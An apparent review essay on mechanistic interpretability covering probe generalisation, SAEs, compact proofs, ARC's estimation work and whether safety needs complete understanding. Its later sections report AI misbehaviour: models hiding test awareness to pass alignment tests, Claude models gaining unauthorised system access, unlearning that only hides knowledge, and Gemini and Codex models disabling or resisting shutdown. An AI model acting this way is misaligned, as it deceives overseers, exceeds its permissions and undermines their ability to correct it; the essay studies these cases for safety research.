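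Comparing the directions of two probes can help explain why one fails on the other's data. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports cosine similarities of at most 0.31 between the directions for correct answers on three sets of questions, in five models. But ordinary cosine similarity gives equal weight to directions along which the activations barely vary, and these can't affect a probe's verdicts. Ying and colleagues correct for this with

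$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the two probes' directions and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations, which records how they vary together. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes carried over, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. Calculating it requires a probe already trained on the new data, however, so it explains failures better than it forecasts them.

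### Probes for deception

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes five deception probes that may have learned to detect something other than deception. Each training pair contained the same answer twice, and only the instructions made one honest and the other deceptive. Three of the probes scored a perfect 1.000 on further examples of this kind, and four scored above 0.95 on a new data set with the same design. On a set of role-plays, where the deception was in the content of the answers, the best score was 0.706.

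The probes may therefore have detected an instruction to deceive rather than deception itself. Model size could also be part of the explanation, since a similar probe that the safety organisation Apollo Research used on a much larger model scored 0.964 on the role-plays.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) also found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the instructions used in training mattered most, accounting for about 71% of the variation in probes' performance. A single probe for every kind of deception improved the score by only 0.032, compared with 0.108 when the best probe for each kind was picked after seeing the results. Getting that larger improvement in practice requires knowing which kind of deception to expect.

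Another approach is to ask the model whether it has just lied and to probe its activations as it answers. *Did you lie?* (2026) trained a separate probe for each of three wordings of the question and found median accuracies of 0.82, 0.79 and 0.79. The information is therefore available under all three wordings, but this result doesn't show whether a probe trained on one would work on another.

### Simplified descriptions

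Researchers also simplify part of a network's computation and study the simpler version. They can then run both versions on new inputs to check whether they match. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small language models that had learned to close brackets correctly, as in "([]){}". The training data had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep.

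The model compares internal vectors for the earlier brackets to find the one it has to close. When the researchers reduced these vectors to four dimensions, the simplified model still made nearly all the same predictions on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original model was still almost perfect, but the simplified one often made mistakes. The reduced vectors seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the unfamiliar patterns required.

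A different simplification made the model attend only to its single best match. This version matched the original model on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. Someone relying on it would have overestimated the original model, whereas the earlier simplification would have led them to underestimate it.

The gap also depended on the kind of new input. Simplified versions of models trained on Java code matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but just as well on Java with deeper nesting. The gap was especially large when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the program. For one component involved in this, agreement with the original was 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages.

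Sparse autoencoders have a related problem. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* that a dictionary learns the directions along which activations vary in its training data, and that a change of language, for example, can make them vary along others. They split the resulting loss into the part that even the best dictionary of the same size would have and the part caused by using an outdated one. Suppose the average squared activation on the new inputs is 4 along direction $x$, 0.1 along $y$ and 1 along $z$, and the dictionary covers only $x$ and $y$. Its average loss is 1, because it misses $z$. A dictionary covering $x$ and $z$ would have a loss of only 0.1, so the other 0.9 comes from using the outdated dictionary.

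Lim and colleagues' method reduces the second part by rotating the dictionary to fit the new activations. It needs a sample of the new inputs, but no labels. Each feature stays active on exactly the same inputs as before, but they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee that the features keep their meanings.

A feature can also seem reliable on unfamiliar inputs simply because it doesn't activate. Zhang and colleagues note that a low rate of false alarms on these inputs doesn't show that a feature detects its concept reliably. Even a feature that accurately detects a concept absent from its training data may cover only part of that concept.

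A description of how a network performs a task may fail when the input is reworded, if the network uses several mechanisms for what people call one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) searched for circuits that perform simple tasks, such as reading which object is in which box and then saying what box D contains. Each circuit was scored on a scale from 0 (no better than having no circuit) to 1 (matching the whole network). In one model, a circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on such questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

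Researchers compared 136 pairs of task variants across four tasks and three models. In 43 pairs, the circuit found for each variant also worked on the other. In 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. These failures don't imply that the network changed, since it may always have handled the variants differently. A good score on a mixed data set wouldn't reveal this. A circuit found on a mixture of addition and box questions scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, even though the circuits for the two separate tasks scored close to zero or below on each other's questions.

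### Concepts that change within a conversation

A network's weights stay fixed during a conversation, but its activations for a word depend on all the text before it. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed common words such as "apple" and "sand" at random on a grid. They then gave Llama 3.1 8B a list of words produced by moving from neighbour to neighbour on the grid. As the list grew, the arrangement of the model's activations for these words came to resemble the grid. In a similar experiment with words placed on a ring, the activations for "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer but on opposite sides in a later one, matching their positions on the ring.

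The old meanings sometimes remained. When the researchers arranged the days of the week in a shuffled ring, the usual weekly loop stayed in the two directions along which the activations varied most, and the new ring appeared in the next two.

This shows that the representations changed, but not that the network used them differently. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the rearrangement in four other models. The models continued the list well when they could do so immediately. They struggled when the list came in a user's message and they had to name the next word in their reply, although the grid was just as clear in their activations. They also did poorly at applying rules such as "move two steps down" to the grid. Some did much better when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so the rule itself wasn't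 the main obstacle.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a change in a model's representations that did come with a change in its behaviour. They trained a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B to distinguish factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They included training examples that followed an "opposite day" prompt, which made the model give wrong answers, to keep the probe from simply tracking the answer the model was expected to give.

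They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The probe still worked on basic science questions, but on questions about chakras it rated the false answers as more factual than the true ones. Gemma's own accuracy on these questions fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. In another conversation, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the probe's ratings switched back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. Science fiction stories had a much weaker effect.

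The network may have changed which statements it treats as true. Or the direction may always have represented something like "what the current speaker would call true", which agrees with the facts as long as the speaker is an ordinary assistant. In that case, the network kept the same concept throughout and the label "factual" was wrong from the start. Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-playing explanation, but they tested only a few conversations and didn't establish the mechanism. Under either interpretation, a monitor that treated the direction as a fixed sign of truth would have been wrong by the end of the conversation. In some cases, steering also had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

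### What a claim about untested inputs needs

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures of this kind begin with a mismatch between claim and evidence. It uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder of causation. Its example is a model that refuses harmful requests unless someone uses a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's training.

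| Rung | Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Activations predict whether the model refuses | One can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Changing the activations changes how often it refuses | The change has this effect under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
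| Counterfactual | On one jailbreak that worked, a certain change would have produced a refusal | The change would have worked on that run | It would work on other prompts |

None of the three supports a claim about untested inputs on its own. A researcher also has to assume that the differences between the tested and untested inputs don't change the relevant mechanism. Suppose adding a certain direction makes a model refuse English requests. Expecting the same for Swahili requests means assuming that the later layers respond to the direction in the same way in both languages. Statisticians call the study of such assumptions transportability. Researchers can use it to identify which differences to check for, but not to show that those differences are absent.

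The claim also has to be identifiable, meaning that the evidence rules out rival explanations that predict different behavior on other inputs. The photographs of wolves in snow couldn't rule these out, and neither could the deception probes' training pairs, which didn't separate deception from an instruction to deceive.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. In about half, the wording could suggest a stronger causal claim than the method supported. This was a pilot study, and they acknowledge that researchers may use verbs such as "encodes" out of habit, without intending a causal claim.

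They also describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable, which seems too strong for simple cases. A researcher can run the same prompt twice with the same weights and change one activation the second time, whereas a doctor can't give and withhold a drug from the same patient at the same moment. Counterfactual claims about concepts are harder to verify, such as what the model would have done if it had recognised the request as harmful. Many different changes to the activations might count as recognising it, and they might lead to different answers.

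### Why some interpretations carry over

In one of the best-known successes, Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet on text alone, yet the Golden Gate Bridge feature was also active on pictures of the bridge. Other features responded both to examples of a thing and to abstract discussion of it, such as code with security flaws and text about security flaws. These are chosen examples, so they don't show how often features carry over like this.

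The dictionary was trained without images, but Claude had learned from both images and text. Claude apparently represented the bridge in much the same way whether it was given the name or a photograph, so the feature responded to both. The result shows that the description could hold beyond the data used to find it, but not what happens on inputs that are also new to the network.

In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) give a more general account of when a rule carries over to new data. They start from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" to mean, roughly, green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but only "green" seems a sensible guide to future emeralds. Aaronson and colleagues prefer rules that depend on as few properties as possible, and "grue"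 depends on the date as well as the colour. They prove that such a rule carries over if the old and new data overlap enough on the properties that matter and on those the rule uses, even if the data differ in every other way.

This fits several of the results. A photograph and a sentence have almost nothing in common on the surface, but they can overlap in the activations used to compute the bridge feature. The deception probes were trained on pairs of answers with the same content, so their training didn't cover role-plays in which the content mattered. How different the inputs look is a poor guide to whether an interpretation will hold. The bridge feature worked in several languages, whereas truth probes got worse on machine-translated statements even after retraining, though translation errors may have contributed.

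Probes can also stay accurate when the inputs change less. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple statements also worked on pairs of statements joined by "and" and, less well, on pairs joined by "or". The results for SAE features are mixed. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that SAE features were better than the original activations for classifying unfamiliar kinds of images, but Lim and colleagues cite the opposite result for language models.

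Researchers can also select for stability. The method in *Certified Circuits* (2026) leaves out parts of an image classifier's circuit that are sensitive to changes in the data. Across altered sets of images, the circuits it found generally overlapped more than those from a standard method. The exception was a set of anomalous images, on which both methods gave variable results.

Selecting for stability works only against the kinds of change that researchers thought to include. Similarly, they can check for the overlap that Aaronson and colleagues require only once they have a sample of the new inputs, and they have no sample of a kind of deception that nobody has imagined. Barez and colleagues still list generalisability among the field's open problems.

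## Can anything be guaranteed about all possible inputs?

Researchers can't test every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{20}$ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, or about $10^{94}$. A computer that had checked a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have covered about $4 \times 10^{26}$ of them. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but even if each token had only ten sensible choices, there would be $10^{20}$ prompts left, which would take the same computer about 3,000 years to check.

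### What a sample can bound

Random samples do support one kind of guarantee. Suppose a label is wrong with probability $p$ on passages drawn independently from some collection. The chance of seeing no errors in $n$ passages is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

So a researcher who finds no errors in $n$ passages can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about $3/n$.

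Suppose a researcher checks 3,000 random passages on which a "coffee" feature is active, and all of them mention coffee. The error rate is then probably below 0.1%. If the feature is active on a million passages a day, up to 1,000 of them could still be about something else, such as coffins.

The bound applies only to passages drawn in the same way. If a new collection makes every passage at most five times as likely as before, the error rate can be at most five times as high, so the researcher can still claim an error rate of at most 0.5%. But the test gives no bound for passages that could never have appeared in the old collection, and someone trying to make the label fail will look for such passages.

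### Proofs that use the mechanism

A network's weights determine what it does on every input, so researchers can also try to use the weights to prove claims about its behavior. The simplest proof is to run the network on every input and record the results. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for shorter proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. This task has about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all for comparison.

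Each transformer had a single layer, which took a weighted average of information from the four positions. Increasing a number by one multiplied its weight by about 3.4. The network then copied the number with the most weight, which was normally the largest.

This explanation shortens the proof because a weighted average can't be more extreme than the values it averages. To prove that the network gets (10, 40, 63, 20) right, it is enough to check simpler inputs with the same largest and last numbers, such as (10, 10, 63, 20) and (40, 40, 63, 20). The proof then needs to cover only inputs with at most three different numbers. Shorter proofs group these inputs further, using the fact that a number's weight depends almost entirely on its size, and assume the worst case for each group.

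| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group cases by how the weights behave | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The networks get 99.92% of inputs right, so the lower figures reflect the limits of the proofs, not mistakes by the networks.

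In a compact proof, a wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to evaluate explanations, however researchers found them. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to evaluate explanations of networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Earlier researchers had published two conflicting accounts of how such networks work, and neither gave a useful guarantee.

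With a new explanation that combined parts of both, researchers could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in a third of the time needed to run every input. The proof builds an idealised network from the explanation and calculates how far the right answer's score exceeds all the others. It then bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the difference is too small to change which answer scores highest, the real network must be right. Such guarantees give researchers a reason to prefer one explanation to another, although two different explanations could both give tight guarantees.

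*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Earlier researchers had described one component of these networks by listing its output for every input, which is accurate but doesn't explain how the component produces those outputs. The paper proposes that the component's ReLUs approximate an integral, much as one estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin strips.

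### Why the proofs don't scale

A proof must allow for the largest error that anything left out of the explanation could cause, and these worst-case errors compound quickly. Suppose each layer can double any error it receives and add up to 0.01 of its own. After 20 layers, the worst-case error is $0.01 \times (2^{20} - 1)$, more than 10,000, even if the actual errors mostly cancel out. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with a single layer. When they simplified several sets of weights separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

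People also had to write these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to generate a proof, in principle, from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of several layers from one set of features. For a whole language model, the error terms were too large for the bound to be informative, but it was somewhat informative within a single layer of ReLU neurons.

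Much of the error comes from treating each neuron as if a single feature controlled it. In a standard crosscoder for a small story-writing model, the largest feature accounted for only 30% of a neuron's total input on average. Adding a penalty during training raised this to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. So researchers can train dictionaries that are easier to reason about, but they can't yet use them to prove anything about a whole model.

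In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied the neighbourhood of a single sentence instead of trying to cover all inputs. They took the activations produced by paraphrases of the sentence and proved bounds that hold everywhere in the smallest convex region containing those activations. For one layer of GPT-2, they could prove that only two or three of the SAE's 20 most active features would remain in the top 20 throughout the region. In one example, a slight rewording replaced features about growing a pathogen with features about workplace culture.

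Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the smallest rewordings. Ladner and Althoff also bound the reconstruction error, because a dictionary whose features were always active would pass the stability test perfectly while revealing nothing about the model. Retraining the SAE cut that bound by about 90%. But their method works on one layer at a time, and it guarantees nothing for a paraphrase whose activations fall outside the region.

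### Estimates that don't rely on samples

When estimating, we can assume that unexplained errors are equally likely to go either way, and so tend to cancel, rather than assuming the worst. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to estimate how often a network will fail by analysing its weights instead of sampling its outputs.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical AI whose output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each condition has a probability of one in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent, so the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Seeing one catastrophe would take about $10^{18}$ random trials, but about three million are enough to estimate the three conditions' probabilities separately.

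ARC calls such estimates mechanistic. It has no formal definition of the word, but the main rule is never to assume that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. Suppose a rough analysis of a network with $2^n$ possible inputs suggests an average output of 0, but the output is 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would put the average at 1, while a mechanistic estimate would be only $100/2^n$, because nothing yet explains why the other inputs should behave like those 100.

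ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. Let $M_\theta$ be a network with weights $\theta$. The principle requires an explanation $\pi$, not much longer than the list of weights, and an estimator $G$ that uses it. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, the estimator must take no more time than about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, and must satisfy

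$$\bigl(G(\theta, \pi, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\bigr)^2 \leq \varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)]$$

The right-hand side is the squared error expected from averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples. As written, the condition is too easy to meet, because the explanation could contain the answer. In the full version, the network has a second input that acts as a question, and the estimates must be good on average over random questions. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

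Such an estimate is easy for a single neuron. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then $3x_1 + 4x_2$ has a standard deviation of 5. The average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 + 4x_2)$ is exactly $5/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 1.99, so no samples are needed. Later layers are harder because their values depend on one another and no longer follow bell curves.

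In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) handle later layers by tracking averages, covariances and more detailed statistics from one layer to the next. They tested this on simple networks with random weights and 256 neurons per layer. For the same amount of computation, the squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than with sampling for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller for four. For eight, the most detailed version of their method did worse than sampling.

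The method did especially well on rare events. If an event has a probability below $1/N$, estimating it from $N$ samples is worse on average than guessing zero, because a single occurrence among the samples makes the estimate far too high. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, the method estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1 in 5,695 with an error of less than 30%.

These results are averages over random networks and don't guarantee a good estimate for any particular one. Wu and colleagues also have no good guarantees for trained networks, whose weights contain structure that the method doesn't account for. ARC has opened a public contest to improve the algorithms, but the contest is also about random networks.

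### Objections to the search for explanations

ARC hopes to handle trained networks by recording structure as training adds it, which may be its only option. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method could learn anything from the code beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC accepts that if somebody scrambled a network's weights in this way, analysing them would be hopeless. The weights would still determine the network's behaviour on every input, but nobody could feasibly work it out for all of them. ARC's researchers don't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of finding structure and using it in an estimate.

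Critics doubt that everything a network does has an explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because "Obama" followed "Barack" in its training text, and the weights contain no further reason. Any account of the model has to include some facts like this without explaining them. But if it can also leave "the model behaves well when asked to" unexplained, it won't reveal a model that behaves well only during tests.

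An explanation could also go beyond what the model has learned. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. A search for the deepest explanation might use all its resources rediscovering gravity, which would reveal nothing about the model.

ARC now lets researchers measure facts about the data, such as how often people ask for homework help, because nothing in nature is trying to mislead them. But they must explain everything the network does with those facts. This division seems right, since it lets researchers measure how often "Obama" follows "Barack" in text but still requires them to explain why the model behaves well when asked. Nobody has shown that the division works for a large trained network, where the same weights hold both the learned facts and the computation that uses them.

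*Returning to ARC*, by the organisation's executive director, describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every pattern in a computation has a good explanation, which the director thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the pattern, which the director thinks is less likely than not. The director puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and thinks a failure could well become clear within six to twelve months.

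### What a guarantee says about concepts

A network with a very low failure rate can still fail on many inputs. If it fails on a $10^{-18}$ share of the $10^{94}$ possible prompts, it fails on $10^{76}$ of them. An average failure rate also doesn't show which inputs the network fails on, whereas an account with complete extent has to give an answer for each input.

Guarantees and estimates also don't have to mention concepts. Running a network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy without identifying any concepts. ARC expects its explanations to be in a formal language, possibly as long as the network and just as hard for people to read. Such explanations could bring us closer to a complete account of the computation without adding anything to a complete list of concepts. The compact proofs about a network that finds the largest of four numbers do contain something like a concept,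 "larger numbers get more weight", because the researchers found it first and built the proofs around it.

A guarantee about a concept's extent requires an exact definition of the concept. Gross and colleagues could state their theorem because "the largest of four numbers" has one. To prove that a feature is active on every photograph of a horse and on no others, someone would first have to define "photograph of a horse" in terms of pixels. If the concept has open texture, no such definition is correct for every case. Researchers can still prove claims that involve no human concept, such as that a feature is inactive on every input in a certain region.

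Some of ARC's other estimates come closer to measuring extent. *Competing with sampling* reports a method for estimating the size of the overlap of random half-spaces. In Xiong's account of language models, a concept is an overlap of half-spaces, so a similar method might estimate how much of activation space the concept covers. But a concept's half-spaces aren't random, and we can't tell from a region's size which inputs fall into it.

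ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* explores a way to pick out a concept without defining it. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and a glider is a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally. In the example, scientists can't see the grid and have only two sensors, A and B. Each sensor detects a live cell on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps, but it does so on 0.01%. The scientists suspect something travels from A to B and call it a glider.

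They then train a model that predicts the sensors and look for the reason it reproduces this pattern. In a new case, they count the pattern as a glider if the same reason applies. If one glider passes A and a different one passes B, the reason doesn't apply, so the method correctly rejects the case. A glider that hits debris, starts to fall apart and recovers after a second collision would probably fail this test, unless such recoveries were common in the training data. A glider from a source that never appeared in training might also fail, although ARC would like to include it.

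The boundary depends on how common each kind of case was and on a threshold the scientists choose, such as explaining 99.9% of the correlation. The method replaces a definition with a rule for extending the concept, but someone still has to decide whether it is the right rule.

### Extending a human concept automatically

Finding the counterpart of a human concept inside an AI is known as ontology identification. Suppose researchers train an AI to predict what the cameras in a vault will show. They then search its internal values for a simple function that answers whether the diamond is really in the vault, using only easy cases that people have labelled correctly. One argument against automating this search starts from two requirements:

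- Safety: the function never answers yes when the true answer is no, though it may answer no when the true answer is yes.
- Generalisation: the function answers yes in at least one case outside the easy ones.

If a method meets both requirements, every new yes is correct, so the researchers can add those cases to the easy ones and run the method again. If this works every time, the process stops only when it has extended the concept from a few easy labels to every case.

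Proponents of the argument see no contradiction in this, but they think it is too good to be true. People extend their concepts to strange cases according to what they care about. Suppose an operation turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog seems healthy, but it starves because no food on Earth can sustain it. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, would be as good as the original. To extend both "healthy" and "diamond" correctly, or to stop extending them at the right point, a method would need information about what people value in dogs and diamonds, which labels for easy factual questions don't seem to contain. The proponents conclude that no automated method can meet both requirements from such labels alone, but they have no proof. They accept that people could still find concepts in a network by studying it piece by piece.

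The argument covers only cases where the question has a right answer. In those cases, the process discovers an existing answer rather than settling something people had left open. A case with open texture has no right answer, so a yes would be a new decision, like a ruling on which woman is the "real" mother. The argument therefore can't show that safe extension would settle cases humans never decided.

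It also assumes that researchers can always find another AI with a suitable function inside it. Even then, covering one new case per round could take $10^{94}$ rounds. If there are infinitely many cases, the process may never cover them all. For example, if the question is whether an essay is about astrology, each round's function might improve on the last only by ignoring one more blank space at the end of the essay. The process would then cover new cases forever without reaching an unfamiliar essay.

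The safety requirement allows no errors, and it is hard to relax. If each round had an independent 1% chance of adding a wrong yes, the chance of 100 rounds without one would be 37%. Later rounds would then learn from any wrong yes as if it were correct.

I think a simpler argument without repetition explains more. Some people might use "healthy" to mean that a dog's organs work, and others to mean that it can also live on the food available. Both groups would label every ordinary dog the same way. A method that starts from those labels, the same question and the same AI will find the same function for both groups. If that function returns yes for the mirror-image dog, it is wrong for the second group, so it has to return no to be safe for everyone.

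Absolute safety therefore allows a yes only when the input fits every concept that people might have meant. That could still be useful, for instance to recognise the diamond in unfamiliar lighting. To say yes in more cases, researchers have to rule out some of the candidate concepts in advance, perhaps by assuming that people mean the most natural one. The researchers' assumption then supplies the missing information about values. For the mirror-image dog, they could check the assumption only by asking people what they meant by "healthy", and some may never have decided.

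## Does safety work need a complete account?

Much of the early interest in mechanistic interpretability came from the hope that it would help with safety. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a blog post by testingthewaters (2026), quotes a 2021 paper that compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. If researchers could do this, they might explain known safety problems, find new ones and perhaps even anticipate problems in models not yet built. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still described the goal as an MRI that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model".

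One proposal, often called enumerative safety, is to list every feature in a model, check what each one responds to and what it does, and conclude that none is dangerous. Its appeal is that the conclusion would also cover untested inputs. The argument is that a model with no concept of deceiving its overseers can't plan to deceive them on any input.

### Presence and absence

Most interpretability findings are claims that something is present in a model. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so. They used natural language autoencoders, which often invent details, and checked the finding with independent methods. The finding can be correct even if many of Claude's other concepts remain undiscovered.

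To claim the opposite, that Claude has no concept of being in a test, the researchers would have needed a complete list of its concepts. A dictionary with no feature for being in a test wouldn't be enough, since Claude may have the concept anyway, just as it could name London boroughs that its dictionary lacked. They would also have needed to know everything that activates each feature, because a feature labelled "exam questions" might also be active on any conversation that looks staged, and that could be the concept they were looking for.

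This is possible for a tiny network. The animal-sorting network from earlier has only two units, and checking both on all sixteen inputs proves that neither is active on exactly the animals that bark.

A complete list of a model's concepts, with the complete extent of each, still might not show that the model is safe. A model needs a concept of deception to follow the plot of a novel or to warn a user about a scam. The danger depends on how the model uses the concept, so enumerative safety also requires an account of part of the model's computation.

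| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The model can represent that it is in a test | One well-supported finding |
| The model took this conversation for a test | A reliable reading of this conversation |
| A monitor will catch every conversation that the model takes for a test | The full extent of one concept |
| The model has no concept of being in a test | A complete list and the extent of every entry |
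| The model has no dangerous concept | The same, and how the model uses each concept |

Developers can monitor a model for one concept without a complete list of its other concepts. An alarm indicates that the concept is present in a conversation, and the lack of an alarm implies that it is absent. To rely on the lack of an alarm, developers have to know how often the monitor detects the concept when it is present, including on new kinds of input.

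Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates the difference between establishing presence and establishing absence, using incidents, which are much easier to list than concepts. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. An automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts, and when Anthropic searched those it found a fourth incident, so the original three findings were correct but incomplete.

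Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts this flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding the known incidents again is only weak evidence that the search catches everything, because a search that catches half of all incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time. All four also came from tests built by the same partner, so other incidents might look different. A complete account of concepts would be harder to check, because nobody can count a large model's concepts the way Anthropic could count its transcripts.

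A model can also behave as if it lacks something that it has. Developers use unlearning methods to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to attack computer systems. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied individual neurons in models trained this way and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A partial understanding of the models was enough to cast doubt on the claim that the knowledge was gone, though it would not have been enough to establish that claim.

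Even an incomplete search can provide evidence that a model has no hidden goal. Suppose auditors think there is a 20% chance that a model has one, and their search detects such goals 60% of the time and never gives false alarms. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 9%. If the search could detect such goals 95% of the time, the chance would fall to about 1%.

To estimate the success rate, researchers need models whose goals they already know. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others, who didn't know the goal, tried to find it. But the searchers had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of them could succeed with what was essentially a clever text search. Nanda and colleagues think it is very unclear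 whether this would work on a real hidden goal.

### The turn to partial understanding

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Lewis Smith, one of its authors, had earlier criticised the strong feature hypothesis. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on "proxy tasks", which are tests on today's models that stand in for problems with future ones.

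The team's main example is Anthropic's existing alignment tests, which stopped working on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

They had got the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and Nanda and colleagues stress that they had a "highly incomplete understanding" of what was happening inside the model. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. Nanda and colleagues raise the possibility that the direction contained concepts related to misalignment and so caused the behaviour itself, though they doubt it. If they are right to doubt it, one intervention was enough to overturn the 0%. The 8% is less informative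 because it doesn't show how often the model would misbehave in situations the tests left out.

The change of direction came partly from disappointment. Nanda and colleagues had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and report no sign that the reconstruction error will go away. Their prediction that classifiers built from a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar inputs mostly proved false. They still rate SAEs highly for discovering things nobody was looking for. Another obstacle is self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers switch one part off, making the results hard to interpret. Current systems also reason in long chains, use tools and act over many turns, which adds complexity.

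In a footnote, they say networks have some legible structure, which shows the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. They are willing to ignore the tail or bound its effects. They say this is giving up "in a strictly technical sense", but that making advanced AI go well doesn't require near-complete reverse-engineering. They want their work to pay off within about ten years and particularly value results within two to five. They regard ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several and don't want it to stop.

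In a 2025 interview on the race to read AI minds, Nanda had similarly said that there was no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want.

Sometimes the team doesn't look inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read its written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added an instruction that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. Palisade later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction. The explanation worked for Gemini but didn't show that a clear instruction prevents resistance in general.

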